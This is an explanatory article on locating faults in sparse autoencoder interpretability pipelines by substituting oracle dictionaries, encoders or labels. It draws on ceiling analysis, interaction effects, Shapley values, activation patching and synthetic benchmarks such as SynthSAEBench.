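# Finding which stage of an interpretability method fails by swapping in oracle components

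## What are the stages of an interpretability pipeline, and what is an oracle component?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between the input and the output. Many of its methods turn the network's internal numbers into statements a person can read, such as "this feature fires on legal text". Such a method works in stages. It starts from an assumption about how the network stores concepts, learns a list of candidate concepts from data, works out which of them are present in a given input, and attaches a description to each. A fault at any stage can make the final description wrong, and it is hard to tell from the description which stage failed.

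An oracle component is a correct or idealised part that a researcher substitutes for a learned one to test the rest of the method. Most published work of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained on the activations of a larger one.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. The list at a given layer is called the activation vector, or activation. Its individual entries, called neurons, rarely mean anything on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

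Directions in the space of activations have proved easier to read than neurons. The linear representation hypothesis states that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, one for each concept. In symbols:

y ≈ Wz

Here y is the activation, each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, and z lists how strongly each feature is present. For a token from a contract, z might have an 8 for "legal text", a 5 for "English", and zeros almost everywhere else. A list with few non-zero entries is called sparse.

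The list z is also longer than y because the network stores more features than the activation has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* splits a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in its main analysis, and Anthropic's summary of the paper lists legal language, DNA sequences and Hebrew text among them. A space of 512 dimensions can fit only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular directions overlap a little, so features that are active together interfere with one another. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

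For anyone trying to get z back from y, superposition is a serious problem. There are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many lists z fit the same activation. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, stress a distinction that is easy to miss: a concept can be linearly *represented* in the activations without being linearly *accessible*, meaning that no linear formula reads it off. Sparsity is what makes recovery possible at all. With a million features of which 100 are active, they calculate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 activation dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. A typical hidden size is 4,096. (The calculation leaves out the constants in the underlying bounds, so the ratio is more informative than either number.)

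### From an activation to a label

Gemma-2B is a small open language model from Google. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, lists feature 1588 of an SAE trained on the model's first layer with the label "references to legal terms or agreements in text". Four stages produced that label.

Before any training, the SAE's design fixed the representation assumption that each activation is a sparse sum of directions with zero or positive strengths. If the model stores a concept in some other form, the error carries into the later stages. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, describe a single axis with "man" at one end and "woman" at the other. A method that doesn't allow negative strengths has to split that axis into two features or lose one side of it. The assumption can also fail because of curvature. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable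 Sparse Autoencoders*, picture activations as lying on curved surfaces that an SAE covers with flat patches, in which case one concept could appear as several features.

Training then produced the dictionary, a set of 16,384 directions that estimates W. A dictionary fails when its directions point the wrong way. For example, feature 1588 might point halfway between "legal" and "financial" and so represent neither. A direction can also be missing, which must happen whenever the dictionary has fewer entries than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider a smaller dictionary normal for language models. For *SynthSAEBench*, their benchmark built on artificial data, they recommend training SAEs with 4,096 directions on data that contain 16,384 features.

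The third stage is inference. For every token, the SAE computes a code, which is a list of strengths for its 16,384 features. The features with non-zero strength form the code's support. Feature 1588 is active on 0.128% of tokens. Inference can go wrong even when the direction is right, because directions overlap. Suppose the "legal" and "financial" directions have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.3, and a token from an earnings report contains "financial" at strength 10 and "legal" not at all. Projecting the activation onto the legal direction gives 10 × 0.3 = 3. An encoder with a threshold below 3 will mark the earnings report as legal text, but one with a higher threshold will miss weak but real legal content.

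A good dictionary need not determine the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders rebuild the activations equally well but switch on different features. So it makes sense to treat dictionary and inference as separate stages, even though an SAE trains them together.

The last stage is labelling. In this example, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the description of feature 1588. The label is probably too broad, since nine of the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most are forms of the word "provision", including "provisioning", which is used in computing as much as in law. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the feature's effect on the model's output rather than what activates the feature.

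In other cases, the failing stage is harder to identify. Neuronpedia labels one feature in GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, "phrases related to legal matters, contracts, agreements, and requests", but the tokens the feature promotes most include "ranging", "totaling" and the fragment "poons". We can't tell from the entry whether the describer erred, the direction is a blend, or the encoder fires in the wrong places.

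### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation y into a code h, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation ŷ:

h = σ(E(y − b) + c)

ŷ = Ŵh + b

The matrix E and the offsets b and c are learned, as is Ŵ, whose columns are the dictionary. The function σ sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small, typically

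‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the strengths in the code, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises them. No term rewards the SAE for finding the features that the model uses, but researchers hope that training for sparse and accurate reconstruction will find them anyway.

SAE variants differ mainly in σ, which acts on the encoder's raw scores u:

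- ReLU replaces negative scores with zero and keeps the rest.
- JumpReLU keeps a score only if it reaches a threshold θ, and otherwise outputs zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest scores (zeroing any that are negative) and discards all others.

The choice between ReLU and TopK affects the strengths as well as the support. A ReLU SAE relies on the λ penalty for sparsity, and that penalty pushes down every strength, including those of features that are present. A TopK SAE doesn't need the penalty because k directly fixes the number of active features (L0).

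### One-pass and per-sample inference

An SAE encoder computes its code in a single pass, using weights that stay the same for every input. The older approach, sparse coding, keeps the dictionary fixed and solves an optimisation problem afresh for each activation:

find the h that minimises ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

This is per-sample inference. When the dictionary is unknown too, classical dictionary learning alternates between solving for the codes and updating W. The problem for the codes alone is convex, so it has no false minima for a solver to get stuck in. FISTA, a standard algorithm for it, works as follows:

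1. Start with every strength at zero.
2. Rebuild the activation from the current code and compare it with y. Raise the strength of each feature whose direction matches what is missing, and lower it where the code overshoots. The update is h − ηWᵀ(Wh − y), with a small step size η.
3. Shrink every strength toward zero by ηλ, and set to zero any that is smaller than that.
4. Start the next round from a point slightly beyond the new code, in the direction of the latest change. This momentum speeds up convergence.
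5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the code stops changing, usually after 100 to 300 rounds.

For the earnings report above, with a step size of 0.75 and a negligible penalty, the first round gives "legal" a strength of 2.25. By the second round, the code also contains "financial". The two together overshoot along the legal direction, so "legal" drops to about 1.1, and later rounds reduce it to zero. A single pass cannot make this correction. Zhu and colleagues show that one step of this kind of algorithm, without momentum and with weights chosen freely by training, is exactly an SAE encoder. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK correspond to different sparsity penalties in the underlying problem.

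Matching pursuit is a compromise between the two. It picks the direction that fits the activation best, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. In its basic form, it doesn't revise earlier strengths. If the token held "financial" at 10 and "legal" at 4, matching pursuit would assign them 11.2 and 3.64, because the first pick also counts the part of "legal" that overlaps with "financial".

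The amortisation gap is the loss from using a fixed encoder instead of the best per-sample inference. ("Amortised" means that the work of inference is done once, during training, for all later inputs.) Bricken and colleagues knew of the stronger solvers and tried several, but chose an SAE because it scaled to their 8 billion training data points and because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", recovering features from the activations that the model itself cannot access. A better solver is therefore not necessarily more faithful to the model, since a code can be the correct solution to y = Wz and still contain information that the rest of the network never uses.

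### What the measures examine

| Measure | What it compares | Stage it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Activations and their reconstructions | Dictionary and inference together |
| Cosine similarity | Learned directions and true directions | Dictionary |
| MCC over directions | The same, after one-to-one pairing | Dictionary |
| MCC over codes | Inferred strengths and true strengths | Dictionary and inference together |
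| Support precision and recall | Features marked active and features truly active | Inference, if the dictionary is usable |

None of these measures evaluates labels or directly tests the representation assumption. On artificial data of the form y = Wz, that assumption is true by construction.

Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations, so 1 means perfect reconstruction. It's popular because it's the only measure in the table that doesn't require knowing the true features, but this also means that good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for several SAE types on the SynthSAEBench data. A TopK SAE and a BatchTopK SAE (which applies the TopK rule across a whole batch of inputs) explained nearly the same share of variance,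 0.897 and 0.891, but their average cosine similarity to the true directions was 0.644 for the TopK SAE and 0.489 for the BatchTopK SAE.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each learned feature with a different true one so that the total match is as high as possible, then averages the match over the pairs. A perfect score is 1. The name covers two measures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare *directions* by cosine similarity, which depends only on the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare *codes* by correlating inferred and true strengths across many inputs, which depends on every stage up to and including inference. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) reports both measures separately. Scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same measure.

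Support precision is the share of features marked active that are truly active, and recall is the share of truly active features that the code marks as active. If 10 of 100 features are active and an encoder marks 90 as active, it can reach a recall of 1 with a precision of 0.11. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found roughly this pattern in some of their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which activated about 90% of features. MCC over codes may not reveal this problem, because differences in strength may still track the true features.

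Two SAEs can have the same low MCC over codes for different reasons. One might have the right directions but an encoder that selects the wrong ones. The other might have tilted directions and an encoder that partly compensates by spreading a concept over several of them. Better inference might fix the first SAE but would do little for the second. Barin-Pacela and colleagues recommend reading MCC alongside cosine similarity and support precision, which would distinguish the two.

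That helps, but it doesn't fully separate the two parts. Computing support precision requires matching learned features to true ones, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues do by comparing directions. If the dictionary is bad, the matching becomes nearly arbitrary, and precision drops however good the inference is. A more basic limit is that these measures can show that both parts are flawed, but not how much fixing either would improve the final result.

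### Oracle components

To find which stage fails, a researcher can replace a part with a correct one and measure again. Engineers of multi-part systems call this ceiling analysis. The correct part might be the true matrix W, the true code for each input, or a description known to be accurate. Correct parts are easiest to get with artificial data, because whoever generates the data knows every feature in them.

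O'Neill and colleagues set up two such tests. In the known-dictionary test, they hold W at its true value, so only inference can fail. In the known-codes test, they train an encoder directly on the true strengths, which removes dictionary learning from the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) replaces both the decoder and the encoder. Its "perfect oracle" SAE has a decoder that holds 4,096 true directions and an encoder that returns the exact true strengths, so its MCC is 1 by construction. Because no part of this SAE is learned, it can test only the benchmark that scores it.

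The term "oracle" comes from statistics. In 1994 David Donoho and Iain Johnstone studied how to clean a noisy signal by writing it as a list of coefficients and setting to zero those that are mostly noise. They imagined an oracle that reveals which coefficients are worth keeping, but not the signal itself, and used the error achievable with its help as a benchmark for methods without it. The error of their own thresholding rule was within a factor of roughly 2 log n of that benchmark, where n is the number of coefficients. Statisticians have since used "oracle estimator" for a method that is told the true support, meaning which coefficients are nonzero. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses "oracle" in a different sense, for language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

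The word "oracle" sometimes refers to a system that is only partly correct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, for example, use it for FISTA running on the true dictionary. The dictionary is correct, but FISTA's codes are only approximately so, because the penalty λ shrinks the strengths even when it leaves the support intact. A solver like this is an approximate oracle, meaning that it is better than the part it replaces but not known to be right. FISTA running on a dictionary learned by an SAE is also an approximate oracle, and in that case it may be impossible for any solver to recover the true codes.

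## How does replacing one stage show where the fault lies?

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, computer scientist Andrew Ng (2018) describes a simple procedure for finding the weak part of a machine-learning system. His example is a program that decides whether a photo shows a Siamese cat. A cat detector finds the cat and crops the photo around it, then a breed classifier classifies the crop as Siamese or not.

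Suppose the program misses a Siamese cat. If the detector's crop shows a pile of rocks, the classifier was right to answer no, and the detector is at fault. If the crop shows the cat clearly, the classifier is at fault. A crop that shows only part of the cat is harder to judge, because a skilled person might still recognise the breed. Ng settles such cases by drawing the correct box by hand and giving the new crop to the classifier. If the classifier now answers correctly, the error counts against the detector, and otherwise against the classifier. In Ng's illustration, 90 of 100 errors trace back to the detector, so work should focus on the detector.

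The procedure extends to a longer chain in which part A feeds B and B feeds C. We first correct A's output and run the rest. If the final answer becomes right, the fault is in A. If not, we correct B's output and check again. If the answer is still wrong, the fault is in C by elimination.

Researchers who study AI agent failures still use much of this logic. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it turns a failed run into a successful one. When a run contains several decisive mistakes, they select the earliest. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also uses a single earliest mistake for each failed run.

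Attributing each error to one stage makes errors easy to count, but it hides cases where more than one stage is at fault. Suppose the crop is bad and the classifier would have failed on a good crop too. Ng's test attributes the error to the classifier alone, so someone who fixes the classifier may find that the program still misses the cat because of the bad crop.

When a researcher tests an SAE's encoder, the result depends on which version of the dictionary is in place, and vice versa. The strengths in a code only have meaning relative to the directions in the dictionary, so even ideal inference can only find the best code for the directions it has. This differs from a chain, where a perfect output from one part makes all earlier mistakes irrelevant.

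### Correcting, spoiling and accumulating

The most common design starts from the learned system and corrects one part, which measures how much fixing that part would help if everything else stayed the same. A clear gain means the part was limiting the system's performance. The absence of a gain is much harder to interpret, because another faulty part may be hiding the benefit.

Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, shows how a later stage can hide the benefit of replacing an earlier one. In a simulated stock market that switches between hidden regimes such as "bull" and "crisis", an investing program estimated the current regime, generated scenarios of future returns, and chose a portfolio. Replacing the estimated regime with the true one changed the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) by 0.041 ± 0.153, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even with the true regime as input,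 the scenario generator reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between bull and crisis periods, so a perfect detector couldn't help much, and the null result doesn't show that regime detection was good enough. When Alzahrani bypassed the generator and used clean historical scenarios, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.465 to 1.141. Alzahrani therefore records a null result as "unresolved" whenever a later stage could be masking the benefit.

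The opposite design starts with every part correct and replaces one with its learned version, so any drop in performance must come from that part. O'Neill and colleagues use this design in their known-dictionary test, where an encoder has to work with the true dictionary. The design shows whether a part would be good enough in an otherwise perfect system, but not how much fixing it would help while the other parts are still flawed. It may also overrate a part that works well on clean inputs but fails on the messy ones it gets in practice. It also requires a correct version of every part, which is hard to get.

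In a cumulative design, the researcher corrects one part at a time, keeping earlier corrections in place, until every part is correct. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Ng does this for a face recognition system that the slides call contrived. Accuracy starts at 85%. It rises to 85.1% with perfect background removal, then to 91% when perfect face detection is added. It reaches 95%, 96% and 97% as perfect outlines of the eyes, nose and mouth are added in turn, and 100% with a perfect final classifier. Ng concludes that face detection and the eyes offer the most room for improvement.

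This design has the advantage that the gains from each step add up exactly to the 15 missing points, but each gain depends on all the earlier corrections. Perfect eye outlines add 4 points once face detection is perfect, but they might add much less with the real face detector, which sometimes finds no face to outline. Changing the order of the corrections can therefore change which part looks worst. The same problem occurs in *AgentGrad* (2026), a method for improving the prompts of multi-agent systems, where correcting the agents from last to first assigned more of the failures to late agents than correcting them in random order did.

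Ng's slides also describe the reverse of the cumulative design, called ablative analysis. Removing groups of features one after another from a spam filter lowers its accuracy from 99.9% to 94%. This explains the filter's advantage over a simple baseline, whereas the face recognition exercise explains the gap between that system's accuracy and perfect accuracy.

### A worked example with two parts

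The following numbers are invented. They are MCC scores over codes for an SAE with two parts that a researcher can swap.

| | Learned encoder | Correct encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dictionary | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Correct dictionary | 0.45 | 0.95 |

"Correct encoder" here means ideal inference for whichever dictionary is in place. In the lower left cell, the researcher has retrained the encoder to work with the correct dictionary.

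Correcting the encoder in the learned system raises the score by only 0.02, so the encoder looks harmless, but putting the learned encoder into the correct system lowers the score by 0.50, so it looks vital. Both measurements are correct, because the encoder's effect depends on the directions. When the directions are wrong, even the best code can't match the true features closely, so better inference helps little, whereas when they are right, the result depends mostly on inference. The dictionary shows a milder version of the same pattern. Correcting it in the learned system raises the score by 0.15, and putting the learned dictionary into the correct system lowers it by 0.63.

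Ng's procedure fails on these numbers because researchers end up blaming whichever component they didn't correct first. Suppose a score of 0.9 counts as success. A researcher who corrects the dictionary first gets 0.45, which is still a failure, so they blame the encoder. A researcher who corrects the encoder first gets 0.32 and blames the dictionary.

The four cells together give a better account. Write S with two subscripts, one for the dictionary and one for the encoder, where 0 means learned and 1 means correct. The interaction is

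I = S₁₁ − S₁₀ − S₀₁ + S₀₀ = 0.95 − 0.45 − 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.48

If the two gains added up, correcting both parts would give 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.47. The actual score is 0.95. The extra 0.48, which is 74% of the total improvement of 0.65, appears only when both parts are correct. The interaction can also be negative when both corrections repair the same errors, because the second then adds little.

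People who want one number per part often use the Shapley value. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. It averages what a part adds over every order in which the parts could be corrected:

- The encoder adds 0.02 if corrected first and 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 if corrected second, for an average of 0.26.
- The dictionary adds 0.15 if corrected first and 0.95 − 0.32 = 0.63 if corrected second, for an average of 0.39.

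The shares add up to the total gain of 0.65 and don't depend on the order in which the parts are replaced. But each share is the part's gain on its own plus half of the interaction, and different combinations of the two can give the same share. For example, another SAE might score 0.30 as learned, 0.56 with a correct encoder, 0.69 with a correct dictionary and 0.95 with both. Its interaction would be zero, but its Shapley shares would again be 0.26 and 0.39. Fixing only the encoder would raise the score by 0.26 in this SAE and by 0.02 in the original one.

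Shapley interactions avoid this by assigning some of the gain to groups of parts. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) provide software for computing them in *shapiq*, and note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of parts. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines one version, which would assign 0.02 to the encoder, 0.15 to the dictionary and 0.48 to the pair. For two parts, these values contain the same information as the table.

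An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple gain because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. If the errors are independent and similar in size, its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. Alzahrani swapped three outputs of the scenario generator in all eight combinations and estimated that 55% of the joint gain came from the interaction between two of them. But with only six simulation runs, the interval around that estimate included zero.

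### Order and interaction in computer vision

Object detection researchers encountered order dependence years ago. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a photo and names them. The evaluation toolkit for COCO, a widely used set of labelled photos, corrected one type of error after another and reported how much each correction added to the standard score, mean average precision. In *TIDE*, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) swapped the order of two corrections for the same set of detections, and the apparent importance of background errors (boxes drawn where there is no object) shrank drastically.

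This happens because the score depends on precision, the share of detections that are right. Removing a batch of false detections raises precision more when few other false ones remain, so error types that the toolkit corrected late looked more important than they were.

TIDE corrects each error type separately, always starting from the original detector. Bolya and colleagues argue that a cumulative analysis describes a situation that never occurs, because no team eliminates every localisation error before starting on classification. That is a good argument if the aim is to choose what to work on next. *TIVE* (2022), a similar toolbox for video, takes the same position.

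The drawback is that the separate gains no longer add up. Mask R-CNN, a common model, scored 58.1. Removing all false positives added 15.9 points and removing all false negatives added 17.8, for a total of 91.8. Correcting both must give 100, because no errors remain. The missing 8.2 points are the interaction from the formula above, here in a real system. Bolya and colleagues discuss the gap in an appendix as an oddity of the metric, but it is fairly large, about a fifth of the distance from the original score to 100.

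TIDE also corrects types of error, which don't necessarily correspond to parts of the system. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) reports that TIDE's localisation errors, where a box is in the wrong place, mostly come from failures in the detector's classification component rather than the part that places boxes.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used people to correct the output of individual parts of a photo-captioning system. In this system, a visual detector lists words for what it finds in the photo, a language model turns the words into 500 candidate captions without access to the photo, and a reranker picks the best one. Crowdworkers repaired the output of one part, the researchers fed it back into the system, and other crowdworkers judged the resulting captions. The most complete round of repairs, on 1,000 photos, cost $1,850.

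| Repaired part | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the visual detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. The separate gains sum to 27.5 points and the joint gain is 29.1, so the net interaction is only 1.6 points, though larger interactions could be cancelling out. The table covers five of the eight possible combinations of the three parts. It leaves out the three pairs, so it's impossible to tell which parts help or hinder each other.

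Individual cases showed clear signs that the language model hindered corrections to the detector's word list. Correcting only the activities in the list ("holding", "riding") slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%, because the language model sometimes combined the corrected words into nonsense, such as a woman "holding an office". In another case, workers removed a wrongly detected computer from the list for a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The language model assigned a low probability to such a bear and produced a caption about a person instead.

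Workers repairing the language model's output could delete bad captions from the ten best candidates but couldn't write new ones. A correct language model would probably have produced a gain of more than 1.5 points, so the small gain reflects the limits of the repair as much as the quality of the original model.

### How common are interactions?

Recent experiments suggest that interactions between stages are common, at least in AI agents. Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, planted faults in a traffic simulation and a database and asked language models to repair them. Each repair consists of a choice of records and a change to apply to them. Because the researchers knew the correct version of both, they could test all four combinations of the model's and the correct components for every repair.

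In the traffic simulation, the interaction was positive in 76 of 114 repairs, meaning that correcting one part increased the benefit of correcting the other. In six repairs, correcting either part alone made the outcome worse, while correcting both improved it. In the database, correcting only the change made 17 of 108 repairs worse, and in all 17 the model had selected records that didn't need repair. In some of these cases, the model's change was too weak, which limited the damage to those records, so the correct, stronger change did more harm. When errors offset each other in this way, a correct component can look like a bad one.

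*DAAF* (2026) reports on a larger set of replacements in AI agents, covering 1,100 combinations of a task and a replaceable attribute. Replacing the attribute had an effect in at least one configuration for 515 of these combinations, but replacing it alone revealed the effect in only 59. For 472 of the 1,100, the replacement helped in some orders and hurt in others. These rates may not carry over to SAEs, because an agent's task is often scored only as success or failure, which hides partial improvements that a graded score like MCC would pick up.

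### The comparison with activation patching

Interpretability researchers use a related kind of swap, called activation patching, to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with prompts like "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on the Louvre prompt, overwrites the activations at one place with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome".

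The swap can go in either direction. Restoring, or denoising, copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted one and tests whether they are sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Corrupting, or noising, copies activations from a corrupted run into a clean one and tests whether the clean activations they replace were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric.

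Their example is a component C that depends on A and B. If C needs both, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either one is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone does nothing because B still works. If the behaviour is scored as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the interaction formula gives +1 when C needs both and −1 when either is enough. The invented SAE above is close to the case where C needs both.

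This kind of redundancy occurs in real models, where some attention heads (units that move information between tokens) compensate when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. A researcher who corrupts only the main head would then measure about 30% of its contribution.

Patching is only partly analogous to swapping in an oracle component, because a clean activation is what the same model computes on a different prompt, and nobody has checked that it is correct. Patching locates where a model handles the difference between two prompts, while an oracle swap tests whether a part does its job well. Tools now support both directions of patching. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score AI outputs during training, has one mode for testing necessity and another for testing sufficiency.

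### A short procedure

1. Choose the score first, and make sure it can register an improvement in every part under test. For an SAE, that rules out cosine similarity between directions, which no encoder swap on a fixed dictionary could change. The rest of the set-up matters too. In Alzahrani's market, perfect knowledge of the regime added 0.07 ± 0.08 to the Sharpe ratio when the investor could only switch between two portfolios, and 0.28 ± 0.08 when each regime could have its own.

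2. Fill every cell, using the same inputs throughout and several training runs for each learned part. Two parts need four cells, three need eight and four need sixteen. If that's too expensive, the all-learned system, the all-correct system, every single correction and every single spoiling make ten cells for four parts. Look at the all-correct cell early on. If it scores badly, the fault lies outside the parts being swapped. Ng describes a self-driving car that steers badly although each part performs at human level on the input it gets. The design is at fault, because no part tells the route planner where the lane markings are.

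3. Retune whatever depends on the swapped part. An encoder that learned to work with one dictionary produces strengths for that dictionary's directions, and its thresholds may be wrong for another. Without retraining, a low score may only reflect the mismatch. Retraining doesn't always help, however. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that improving one model can harm a later one even after the later one has been retrained, for example because it is too simple to exploit the better input. The original system should get the same amount of tuning, or the swap will take credit for it. In a subset of the traffic repairs that had missed most of the affected records, Ye and Hu found that tuning the size of the change raised average recovery from 0.113 to 0.437, where 1 matches the correct repair. Correcting the choice of records and leaving the change alone reached 0.794.

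4. Report the interaction and its margin of error along with all the cells. In the invented example, it would be accurate to say that the dictionary's Shapley share is 60% of the possible improvement. A reader who sees only that figure might expect a gain of 0.39 from a perfect dictionary, when the actual gain with the learned encoder is 0.15.

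## Where can the correct parts come from?

The more realistic sources of correct parts are less exact. Artificial data provide every correct part but may not resemble data from a real language model, for which almost no correct parts are known. The table lists the sources from most to least exact.

| Source | What it supplies | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations | The true dictionary and codes | Activations have the form that the generator gives them |
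| Networks built around a known algorithm | The variables, their names and their place in the network | Small programs resemble what large models do |
| Games and other data with a known state | The true value of chosen properties for each input | The network represents those properties as people define them |
| Labelled text and images | The presence or absence of a few attributes | Each label matches something in the network |
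| The model's own activations | A perfect reconstruction | Good reconstruction reflects good features |
| Stronger solvers and human judges | Better codes or better descriptions | The solver's objective, or the judge's reading, is right |

### Synthetic activations

Synthetic activations can supply the true dictionary, the true codes or both, but not labels, because the features of an artificial dictionary have no meaning to describe.

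The simplest generators switch features on independently. One toy experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* combines 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Real concepts depend on one another. For example, a text about golden retrievers is also about dogs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench, released in February 2026, to include such dependencies.

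Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. 10,880 of the features are in 128 trees, and the other 5,504 are not in any tree. Each feature above the bottom level of a tree has four children, so a tree holds 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. A child can fire only when its parent does, and siblings can't fire together, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Firing rates have a long tail, with base rates from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. On average, 34 features are active at once.

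The generator draws an activation as follows:

1. Draw a random number for every feature from a bell curve. The numbers depend partly on 25 shared factors, so some features tend to come out high together. Switch on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold, which is lower for common features.
2. Give each active feature a strength, drawn around a mean between 4 and 5.
3. Switch off every child whose parent is off. Where several siblings are on, keep one at random. Then scale each child's strength by its parent's, so that a strong "dog" goes with a strong "golden retriever".
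4. Multiply each direction by its feature's strength, add up the results, and add a fixed offset.

The pruning in step 3 would make children too rare, so the generator switches them on more often in step 1. If a parent fires on 10% of samples and its child should fire on 2%, step 1 has to switch the child on in 20% of samples. A further correction compensates for children that are dropped in favor of a sibling.

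The directions are random, apart from a short optimisation that pushes them away from each other. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in Gemma-2-2B, a model with roughly three times as many dimensions. A benchmark with far fewer features can match that overlap because overlap grows very slowly with the number of features.

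### What SynthSAEBench reproduces

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on this data, each with the recommended 4,096 directions. One was the Matryoshka SAE, in which the first 128, 512 and 2,048 features must each rebuild the activation on their own, as must the full set. This pushes general concepts to the front of the dictionary. Another was the matching pursuit SAE, which computes its codes by matching pursuit and has no separate encoder. Several results match what researchers had already seen on language models:

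- Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and their features were the best classifiers, but they reconstructed the activations poorly.
- Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed best, but had poor MCC and poor classification.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed about equally well.
- Allowing more active features raised recall and lowered precision.
- SAE features were worse classifiers than linear probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled activations. The best SAE reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.88. Probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974.

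The match makes the generator more credible, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction because researchers had published these behaviours before the benchmark existed.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training, not the representation assumption. That holds for their data, which satisfies the assumption by construction, but a real model could have both problems. Some of the shortfall also comes from the SAEs' size. An SAE with room for only a quarter of the features can lower its reconstruction error by mixing several features into one direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see this as part of the problem to solve. Even swapping in a correct dictionary of 4,096 directions would leave out 12,288 features.

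The matching pursuit result needed synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the amount of superposition by lowering the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the directions overlap more. As the number of dimensions fell, explained variance rose for matching pursuit SAEs but fell for the other SAEs. The MCC and F1 scores of the matching pursuit SAEs dropped. Their explanation is that a more flexible encoding procedure can use accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild the activation without learning the true features.

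Each SAE in this comparison learned its own dictionary along with its way of computing codes, so the comparison isn't a swap. It suggests that training with a more flexible procedure can produce a worse dictionary. It doesn't test whether matching pursuit would beat an ordinary encoder on the *true* dictionary.

### How much depends on the generator

Matching pursuit gave the opposite result with a different generator. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) used 20 concepts: 11 parents and nine children, with three children under each of three parents. When concepts on the same level overlapped only a little, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged children into their parents. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. Only the matching pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the sibling relations.

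The two generators differ in geometry as well as size. In the 20-concept data, parents are exactly perpendicular to children, whereas in SynthSAEBench the tree determines which features fire together but not their directions. Perpendicular levels suit matching pursuit because subtracting a parent's contribution leaves its children's contributions unchanged. Costa and colleagues say that they designed their SAE for this kind of structure and that it may fit other data poorly.

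Reconstruction on real models can't settle the disagreement. The matching pursuit SAE also reconstructed activations best on four vision models, but it would do so whether it had found the true features or was exploiting overlaps.

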